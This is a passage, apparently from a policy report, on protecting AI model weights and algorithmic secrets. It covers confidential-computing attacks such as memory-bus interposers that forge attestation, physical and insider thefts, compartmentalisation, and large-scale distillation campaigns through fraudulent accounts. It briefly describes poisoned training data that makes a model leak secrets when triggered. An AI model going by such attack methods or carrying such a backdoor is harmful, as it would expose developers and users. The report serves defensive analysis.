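| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Inference on one GPU, with unmodified software | 35% to 39% |

Adapted software slows down much less than unmodified software because it changes how the CPU sends work to the GPU. Each instruction takes at least 12 microseconds longer than usual to cross the encrypted link, and producing one token can take well over a hundred instructions. In a simplified test with 181 instructions per token, the protection made the work 2.41 times slower. When the software sent all the instructions as a single package, the slowdown was only 4%. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange large amounts of data and have to encrypt all of it.

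Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that benefits from low overhead figures, though NVIDIA reports a similar result for inference. They tested a single server, while the largest models run on many. They also assumed the system was secure and measured only its overhead.

### What physical access still allows

A GPU has to calculate with the actual weights, so they must be decrypted somewhere inside it. The sources conflict on how exposed the weights are in the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100 protected neither this memory nor the direct links between GPUs, and expected the next generation to encrypt both. *CloakLM* agrees about the links, but reports that even the newer chips only control access to the memory and leave its contents unencrypted. Until this is settled, a developer should probably assume that the weights are readable there.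 Reading them would still be hard, because the memory is sealed inside the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who opens the package has a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA does not claim that its system stops this kind of attack.

The server's ordinary memory, which sits on removable modules, has proved much easier to attack. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a memory module and the main board and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The traffic is encrypted, but recent Intel and AMD server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same output, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The researchers used this to recover the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports.

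With that key, an attacker can forge a report for any machine. Chuang and colleagues ran unprotected software that passed as protected, and they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The Intel machines they attacked had a fully trusted, up-to-date status, so a remote developer checking the reports would have seen nothing wrong.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack also requires control of the server's operating system. A burglar would seldom have that, but the datacenter's owner controls both the operating system and the hardware. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), says its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix existing processors with an update. The researchers say users "must ensure they trust their cloud", but confidential computing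 was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded cloud datacenters are better protected against such attacks, because someone has to install the device by hand. The guards are a fair defence against outsiders but give no protection against the company that employs them.

Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret, so anyone who has the secret can imitate the processor.

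Confidential computing is still worth having. It stops a curious administrator, another customer on the same hardware, or a hacker who has taken over the provider's management software, and these threats are much more common than a team that physically modifies the hardware. It also makes theft harder for the owner, who might otherwise need only a login but now needs skilled people, physical access and a willingness to tamper with customers' machines.

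### Sending the weights only to approved machines

Developers face a stronger version of the same problem when customers want a model on their own premises. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The developer signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. When the machine starts, it requests a single-use challenge from a key server. Its attestation reports tie this challenge to the running software and to a key for the reply. The key server checks the signatures, confirms that the reports are fresh and that nobody has revoked the certificates, and then encrypts the key to the weights so that only this launch can decrypt it.

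The single-use challenge prevents an attacker from replaying an old report from an honest machine. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change, but this would not retrieve weights that someone had already copied.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public version's 91 tests are much weaker evidence. Pogorelec found that they use made-up attestation data and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks, so passing them shows only that the program's logic works. The standard also cannot distinguish a genuine hardware key from one an attacker has extracted from a chip. Revoking the key helps only after the developer learns of the theft.

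A developer can reduce this risk by trusting fewer processors. If the key server accepts every genuine Intel processor, a key extracted from any one of them could be enough to obtain the weights. Chuang and colleagues describe two stricter policies that some operators have begun to adopt. One requires proof that the machine is in a secure cloud facility, and the other accepts only listed processors known to be in secure locations. Both help against outsiders, but the developer still relies on the cloud company to keep those locations secure.

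NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin platform, now in full production, extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. StorageReview adds that the rack encrypts data on every link between its chips. A large model could then run across many GPUs without exposing its weights as they move between chips. Even with the links encrypted, someone might still be able to read data from the chips' own memory, and neither account describes an independent attempt to break the new system.

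### Hardware supply chains and side channels

A developer that uses confidential computing trusts the provider less but the chip's manufacturer more. NVIDIA creates the secret keys, signs the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and vouches for the results. Gu and colleagues found that most of the components involved were closed to inspection. If someone stole NVIDIA's signing keys or hid a weakness in its firmware, a tenant's checks would probably still pass.

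Even if chips are made as designed, someone could tamper with them, or with a server's many other parts, in a factory, warehouse or truck before the server is switched on. Attestation covers the software that a chip has measured, but not everything attached to the board. In the TEE.fail experiments, machines kept their trusted status with a recording device plugged in. Finding such a device requires opening the server, which a tenant usually has no right to do.

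Side channels, such as the time a calculation takes or a chip's power use and radio emissions, raise a similar problem. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research on electromagnetic leaks from NVIDIA's GPUs. The chip's manufacturer can close some of these channels. In confidential mode, NVIDIA restricts the precise timers and performance-monitoring tools that a spying program might use, which made Asad and Grunseid's own measurements unreliable. Leaks through radio emissions and power use call for protections for the building, like those in the SL5 draft, which only its owner can install.

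A tenant can do a little to protect its model without the datacenter owner's help. *CloakLM* shuffles the order of the weights and scatters them across the GPU's memory, so that a stolen copy of the memory is scrambled. It needs no new hardware and slows the model very little. It is meant to make theft harder but does not guarantee secrecy, because an attacker who controls the operating system can work out the original order.

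Lasting repairs have to come from the chip makers. *TEE Anchor* explains that fixing the memory weakness means changing the encryption circuits inside the processor, so tenants must wait for a new generation of chips and then for their provider to buy it. Gekker and colleagues argue for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Hardware that withstands attacks by its owner may be a good candidate, since most cloud customers have never asked for it.

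### Attacks on buildings and thefts in transit

Large datacenters are also targets for physical attack. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck several Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power failures, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was still effectively offline in September. In the Emirates, Amazon had given up on recovering data held only in one of its three zones.

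A zone is one or more datacenters with separate power and networks, and customers spread their data over several zones so that a failure in one does not affect the others. This works well against fires and power cuts, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that it works much less well when an attacker hits several facilities in the same region. Most customers recovered after the strikes because they could restore backups elsewhere or copy data that was still accessible.

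In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). TechSpot was relaying an announcement in Iranian state-linked media, so the July strike is much less certain than the March strikes, which Amazon confirmed.

An AI developer would lose less data in such an attack than many other customers. It can keep an encrypted backup of the weights in another country and store the key somewhere else. Replacing the lost computing power is much harder. One of Amazon's business partners told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce capacity for AI has become. A developer that ran its best model at only one site could lose the whole service in one strike.

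Sabotage can be as simple as switching off the work, with no explosives needed. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the host machine can do this at any time. An intruder who takes over the provider's management systems can do the same.

Criminals have also been stealing the equipment before it arrives. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, cites an NBC investigation that found about two dozen such thefts in the United States since 2025, with losses of more than $100 million since June 2026 alone. In one case, a driver rammed an unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a datacenter in Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer turned up a few days later without its $13 million of equipment. A server rack worth $10 million disappeared on its way to Texas after a similar collision, and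 someone had also interfered with its GPS tracker.

*Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the problem at $150 million. Thieves seem to be choosing their targets more carefully. TechSpot cites CargoNet figures showing that cargo thefts of all kinds fell 26% in a year while the value of the stolen goods more than doubled. In April, thieves took 34,560 cables and 96 network switch modules bound for a datacenter from a shipment between Mississippi and Texas.

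The $100 million lost since June is small for the industry, about 0.05% of the $220 billion that Amazon alone committed to capital spending in 2026. CargoNet's parent company, Verisk, told Fortune (2026) that disruption can cost a company several times the value of what it lost. New equipment has no model weights on it, so none of these thefts exposed a model. But they show that organised groups can find out when a valuable shipment will travel and get past its escort. A spy with the same information could alter a few servers and let the truck arrive on time, and the buyer would have no missing cargo to investigate.

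### The leverage of a few owners

A developer whose models run in another company's datacenter depends on the owner for computing capacity as well as secrecy. The owner decides who gets scarce capacity first, what it costs and whether to renew the contract. Encrypting the weights doesn't remove this dependence, because an owner that cannot read them can still turn off the machines. The owner can also see how many machines a developer uses and how busy they are. An owner that develops its own models, as Google and Microsoft do, can use this information to learn something about a rival's sales and research.

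The owner also determines how much security a tenant can buy. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that in September 2025 only Microsoft and Google offered H100 chips with confidential computing for production use. Developers renting from other providers had to switch or go without it. A small customer is unlikely to persuade a provider to install shielding or let outsiders inspect its servers, but a developer that fills whole datacenters has a better chance because the provider would struggle to replace that customer.

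Datacenter owners rely largely on one chip maker, NVIDIA, which has about 92% of the market for AI chips according to *CloakLM*. A developer that changes providers will often get the same chips, with the same flaws and with attestation that depends on the same signing keys.

The usual protection against a powerful supplier is to have several. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so no one of them can easily shut Claude down. But each additional provider is another company that could lose the weights, with its own staff, buildings and executives. The Microsoft deal made Anthropic less dependent on its existing hosts, but in his post Habryka considered it the largest new risk because he thought Microsoft's datacenters were less secure than Amazon's or Google's.

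A developer can limit this conflict by placing older or smaller models with every provider and keeping its newest model with the provider that offers the best protection until a stronger model replaces it. Customers of the other clouds would have to wait for the best model, and the favoured provider would gain still more leverage over the developer. A developer that built its own datacenters would no longer depend on a cloud provider, but it would still depend on the chip makers and would have to hire, vet and watch the guards and technicians itself.

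## Protecting the developer's staff, code and research secrets

Model weights can be stolen from a datacenter even if its physical security is perfect and its technicians are honest, because someone at the developer has the authority to order a transfer. Other employees hold passwords, write research code or know the methods behind the next model. A thief can approach any of these people without access to a server that holds weights.

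*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on model weights to algorithmic secrets, or "insights". An insight may be a way to train a model with less computing power, a method for cleaning data or a technique that makes a trained model reason better. The study draws on 20 experts and lists 44 ways to steal insights. Six are new, including friendly questioning of staff, watching a screen over someone's shoulder and approaching former employees.

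The experts worried most about people, both spies who recruit staff and employees who accidentally reveal secrets at a conference or a party. They also thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a former employee. RAND wants weights to stay on servers from SL2 upwards, but research insights are also on laptops, in chat channels, in slides for executives and in people's memories, so a company has no single exit to guard. Datacenter security still helps a little because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

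Like model weights, a raw collection of training data may be large enough that a bandwidth limit would slow its theft, but the method for choosing and cleaning the data may fit on a page. Attackers may also want to insert data of their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poisoned training data that later makes a model gather or leak secrets when it encounters a trigger.

### Thefts from AI companies

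The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved an employee with a valid login. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began to found another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

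Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but left the theft counts in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned his company, along with a Chinese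 start-up investor and three related entities (VOA Chinese, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft by Ding, the former engineer, "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft still went on for about 11 months. Under a 10 Mbit/s cap, 2,000 pages of plain text (roughly six megabytes) would take about five seconds to transfer, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take 18.5 days. Much of what Ding took was the design of Google's datacenter systems, so even secrets about the datacenter can leave through the developer's office network.

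OpenAI's 2023 breach also involved information about research. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder had read an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI did not report the breach to the authorities. The Fireworks intruders used company credentials, so weak password protection can expose weights too.

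Criminal penalties may not deter many people. Ding received a short sentence, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a man working in Arizona received only time served for conspiring to steal chip-design data. For an engineer, the offer of a senior job at a foreign company can easily outweigh that risk, so developers have to make the theft itself harder.

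### Limiting what one person can take

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance per year of stealing them, whether for money, out of anger or under threat. The chance that at least one person steals them in a given year is then about 40% if 50 people have access and about 10% if ten do.

If every transfer needs two people's approval, a thief needs two corrupt employees. On the same assumptions, the chance of there being at least two corrupt employees falls to about 9% among 50 people and 0.4% among ten. These figures are optimistic because they assume each employee is corrupted independently. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee has good reason to look for a second, and the first can suggest whom to approach.

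The SL5 draft requires two people to approve operations on the most capable models' weights, and one of them must be a specially vetted custodian. A company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. The measure stops a lone insider or a hacker with one stolen password. It fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if an attacker takes over the approval system. It also does little to protect research secrets, because an employee allowed to read a document can remember its contents.

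Temporary access reduces the risk further. Employees receive special rights only for the length of a task, so a password stolen on another day is much less useful. But an attacker who controls an employee's laptop during the task can still use those rights.

For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely most on compartments, which divide research into parts and give each person only the parts their work requires. The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same classes of attackers as SL1 to SL5. Compartments become stricter at each step:

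- **ISL2.** Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it.
- **ISL3.** The company defines formal compartments with codewords, lists of members and separate confidentiality agreements. Its login systems enforce the boundaries.
- **ISL4.** Encryption and the operating system separate the compartments, so even an administrator in one cannot read files in another.
- **ISL5.** Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate channels.

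If a company divides its research into compartments, even a planted employee who passes every check should learn only one part of its methods. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments prevent. Compartments also cannot protect a small idea that is valuable by itself, since any one member of the compartment can leak it.

### Vetting and monitoring

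The SL5 draft divides jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to the most capable models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and each higher level adds further requirements.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
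| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring and more frequent screening | Reporting of foreign contacts, restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work in compartments; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians of the weights, restrictions after leaving |

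Only SenL-5 staff may enter the shielded rooms without an escort. Everyone else, including people at SenL-4 and outside suppliers, needs a SenL-5 employee with them throughout the visit.

Vetting can catch a planted candidate with a false history, or someone whose debts or undisclosed ties make them easy to pressure. It works less well against employees who change after joining. Ding had worked at Google for three years before the thefts, which began when a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. His 11 months of copying could have fallen between two screenings even at the SenL-5 interval. The SenL-3 restrictions on second jobs would have covered his Chinese businesses, but a company can enforce them only if the employee reports the job or someone else finds out.

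Private companies also lack a government's intelligence files and legal powers. Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, but they leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

Monitoring covers the time between screenings. Some programs learn an employee's usual behaviour and flag departures from it, such as suddenly opening another team's files. Others block uploads to personal accounts. These tools are well suited to catching or preventing bulk copying like Ding's. They cannot detect or stop a researcher describing a method over dinner, and they may miss someone who takes a few pages a week from files they use every day.

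At ISL4, a company can give each group a slightly different false detail, so that if one leaks, the company knows which group it came from. It can also require employees to take holidays, so that whoever covers their work may notice something odd. But monitoring can harm honest staff. According to government guidance reproduced in the SL5 draft, anger at work and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes, but using personnel records to look for these signs raises serious privacy concerns. Monitoring software might not distinguish an employee with a genuine safety complaint from one who is a threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards.

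### Software from outside the company

An attacker can also get code into the company without recruiting anyone. AI developers build on open-source packages, and anyone can publish one. In one common attack, the attacker publishes a malicious package under the name of a company's internal package, and the company's systems may then download the malicious version by mistake. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study considered attacks through outside software highly feasible for every class of attacker.

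A company can freeze each package at a version its staff have reviewed, and try unfamiliar code on separate machines first. This stops a malicious update from spreading automatically. It doesn't help if the reviewed version already contains a hidden attack, and a frozen package also misses security fixes until someone reviews the update. At ISL4, the company makes its builds reproducible, meaning that the same source code always yields the same program. Two teams can then build the program separately and compare the results to detect tampering during the build. The comparison can't detect malicious source code, because both teams would build the same bad program.

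AI coding assistants can also leak secrets between compartments. An assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets when someone on another team asks an innocent question. ISL4 prohibits assistants that run outside the company's premises. An AI developer can use its own model instead, but must still give the assistant no more access than the person using it has.

### What Congress has asked, and what the companies disclose

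On April 29, 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists their nine questions, with answers due by May 26. The senators asked how the companies vet and monitor staff, how many people have privileged access to weights, whether the companies believe they can protect weights and other sensitive insights from China, and whether they would tell the government about a suspected theft.

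Representative Ro Khanna later sent similar letters to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to 中财网's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a Chinese news brief from October 1. He asked for data on all known attempts by hostile actors to obtain weights. No replies to either set of letters appear to be public. The answers on staff numbers and attempted thefts would be especially useful, because outsiders have almost no other way to judge how well measures against insider threats work.

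Published safety policies are a poor substitute for direct evidence of a company's security. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores cover risk management in general, and they measure written commitments, so a company with good security but a vague policy would score badly.

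Witnesses at congressional hearings have been pessimistic. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said the United States was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if China's ruling party decided to steal them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that former officials told another committee in July that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. These are expert opinions, and neither account describes a test of a particular company's defences.

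Grassley and Banks also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, and which jobs are closed to them. Their letter cites a report that China's intelligence service targets ethnic Chinese people and puts pressure on those with family or money in China. Some employees face this risk, but a ban on Chinese nationals would exclude many loyal researchers and miss anyone else a spy could bribe. The government has already gone further in one case, with an order that made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. CyberScoop quotes senators criticizing the order. The SL5 draft instead sets requirements by job, and includes questions about foreign contacts and travel.

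### How long a secret lasts and what a thief gains

If algorithmic secrets leak whatever a company does, most of the effort put into compartments is wasted. The argument that they will leak anyway is strongest for simple ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Someone could reveal that mechanism in a phone call.

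Rivals can also learn from a product what to look for. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a model of similar ability. Other secrets may last longer. Google published the transformer in 2017, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early method for training models on human feedback the same year. Those ideas spread quickly because their inventors shared them, so their spread is little evidence of how long they could have stayed secret.

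Staff moves are harder to assess, because neither a departing researcher nor the new employer has a reason to report what the researcher passed on. California, where many leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids taking documents or disclosing secret methods, but a company would struggle to prove that a former employee had used a remembered idea.

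Larger secrets are easier to keep because nobody can memorise them and copying them leaves traces that monitoring can detect. A complete training system may need tens of thousands of lines of code, and the material Ding took ran to 2,000 pages. Protection may also need to last only until competitors find the same method themselves, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say could take weeks to years, so delay is a more realistic goal than permanent secrecy.

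What the thief gains depends partly on computing power. Stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone who can train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods have made training about three times as efficient each year, while the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold. Together these increase effective computing power, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, about 15-fold a year. This gives a rough measure of how far a thief is behind:

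lag in years = log(developer's effective computing power ÷ thief's) ÷ log(15)

Suppose the thief's methods are two years old, and therefore one-ninth as efficient as the developer's.

| Thief's computing power | Lag without the stolen methods | Lag with them |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the developer's | 10 months | None |
| One-tenth | 20 months | 10 months |
| One-hundredth | 30 months | 20 months |

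The theft saves about ten months in every row, but only a thief with comparable computing power catches up. The calculation probably overstates the benefit, because much of the last two years' progress is public and a thief also needs data and skilled engineers. But stolen methods can improve every later model, while stolen weights go out of date. A thief without enough chips could also sell the methods to someone who has enough.

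DeepSeek's models show that good methods can achieve a lot but still need a lot of hardware. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for its V3 model's final training run, but analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. At the April hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, said that leading AI researchers consistently attributed Chinese companies' rapid progress mainly to access to American computing power and to distillation, which does not require spies or stolen passwords.

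## Copying and misuse through the product

Even a datacenter that never loses its model weights has to send answers to paying customers. A competitor can train its own model on those answers, and a criminal can use them directly. Both usually start with an account that looks like any other customer's.

### How distillation works

Distillation involves two models, a "teacher" that gives answers and a "student" that learns from them. The company making the copy needs a student model to start with. It then takes four steps:

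1. **Queries.** The company writes a large number of questions and tasks that call for the abilities it wants, or has a model write them.
2. **Answers.** It sends them to the teacher and saves the responses.
3. **Filtering.** It discards bad responses, for example by running the teacher's code to see if it works.
4. **Training.** It adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to give the same responses.

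The usual measure of error in the last step is

error = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the teacher's response, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token the teacher chose. Training lowers this error across all the saved responses. A developer that distills its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to tokens it did not choose. An outsider usually sees only the chosen tokens, so its student learns less from each response.

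Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is especially useful to someone training a copy, because it shows how to reach an answer that may be only a single number. The original model can also grade the copy's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and such grades can guide training by trial and error.

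Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. The copier saves time and research costs, but doesn't get the teacher's weights or training methods and still needs chips to train and run the student. The student also lacks the teacher's safeguards. Some of these are separate programs that check requests and answers, so the student wouldn't have them even if it imitated the teacher perfectly.

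### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee on February 12, 2026. According to The News, the memo described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees who were developing ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. It also described code for automatically collecting model outputs. The passages quoted in the press don't include the number of accounts or exchanges.

Later in February, Anthropic reported that it had found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In June, Anthropic told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare. By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba had reached 151 million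 exchanges between May and July, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

In an April 23 memo to federal agencies, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios also accused foreign entities based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no companies. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), released on September 8, was much more specific. It alleges that six companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

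| Company | Models it allegedly distilled | Purpose given in the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Training R1 and V3, especially in reasoning and specialised fields |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Training Kimi K2 and K3, including in software engineering and maths |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Improving its models' programming, customer service and image creation |
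| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Improving M2's reasoning and programming |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 and its successors | Improving Step 4's programming and work as an agent |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Building its own models |

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

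Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, a month before the oldest Claude model on the list. The list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so using it required no fraudulent account. These problems don't undermine the main accusation, but they make the lists weak evidence of which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

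China rejected the advisory the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson attributing the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened to retaliate against any action taken on this pretext. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits over their own use of copyrighted work.

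The ministry's defence of distillation leaves most of the dispute unresolved, because the advisory also describes the technique as legitimate and objects to the fraud and the scale. The evidence for the fraud comes mostly from Anthropic, which says it matched network addresses, payment methods and request data, and traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Outsiders can't check the records, and Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to publicise the problem, including its support for limits on chip exports to China. But OpenAI and three government agencies have made similar accusations, so it is very unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaigns.

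Measures against weight theft would have done little about any of this. If each response to Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens, the campaign produced about 24 gigabytes of text on its busiest day. That is 2.2 Mbit/s, or roughly 2% of the output of a service that sends a terabyte a day, so a bandwidth limit set for such a service would not have been triggered. A check that the answers were genuine model output would have passed them all, because Claude wrote them.

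### How close a copy gets to the original

American officials say that distilled models remain inferior. According to Kratsios's memo, as quoted by Asia Times, these models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on selected tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying that Chinese companies that distill American models "can never get ahead of us".

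DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reports a controlled comparison of two ways to train the same open model with 32 billion parameters. One version practised on problems by trial and error, while the other learned from about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a model about 20 times larger.

| Test | Trial and error | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
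| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The distilled version was weaker than R1 on every test but much closer to it than the version that practised alone was. The gap narrowed least in science, where a smaller model may know fewer facts. Because DeepSeek was copying its own model, it had the complete reasoning and did not need to hide the copying. An outsider would probably do worse with the same number of examples.

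Anthropic has tested how much a model's reasoning matters to distillation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, failing about 44% more often. Without the student's score before distillation, these figures don't show how much of the gap with Claude either version closed, but a company with access only to summaries could evidently still build a capable coding model.

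It is less clear whether the gains spread to subjects outside the copied data. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the data hardly covered. Anthropic now reports that gains in reasoning do spread, so a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. The older experiments trained weaker models and did not use long reasoning, so both findings could be correct. If Anthropic is right, blocking questions about dangerous subjects would not stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because a copier can teach its model general reasoning with answers about maths and programming.

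Bessent's "never" seems too strong. A company that only copies will stay behind, since it has to wait for each new teacher model, collect its answers and train on them. But the wait can be short. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company can also train its own model further after distillation, so that model isn't limited to the teacher's level. Alibaba reportedly copied Claude's answers and also had Claude help build training environments and research new model designs.

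### Using a model without permission

In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public, through a vendor's environment.

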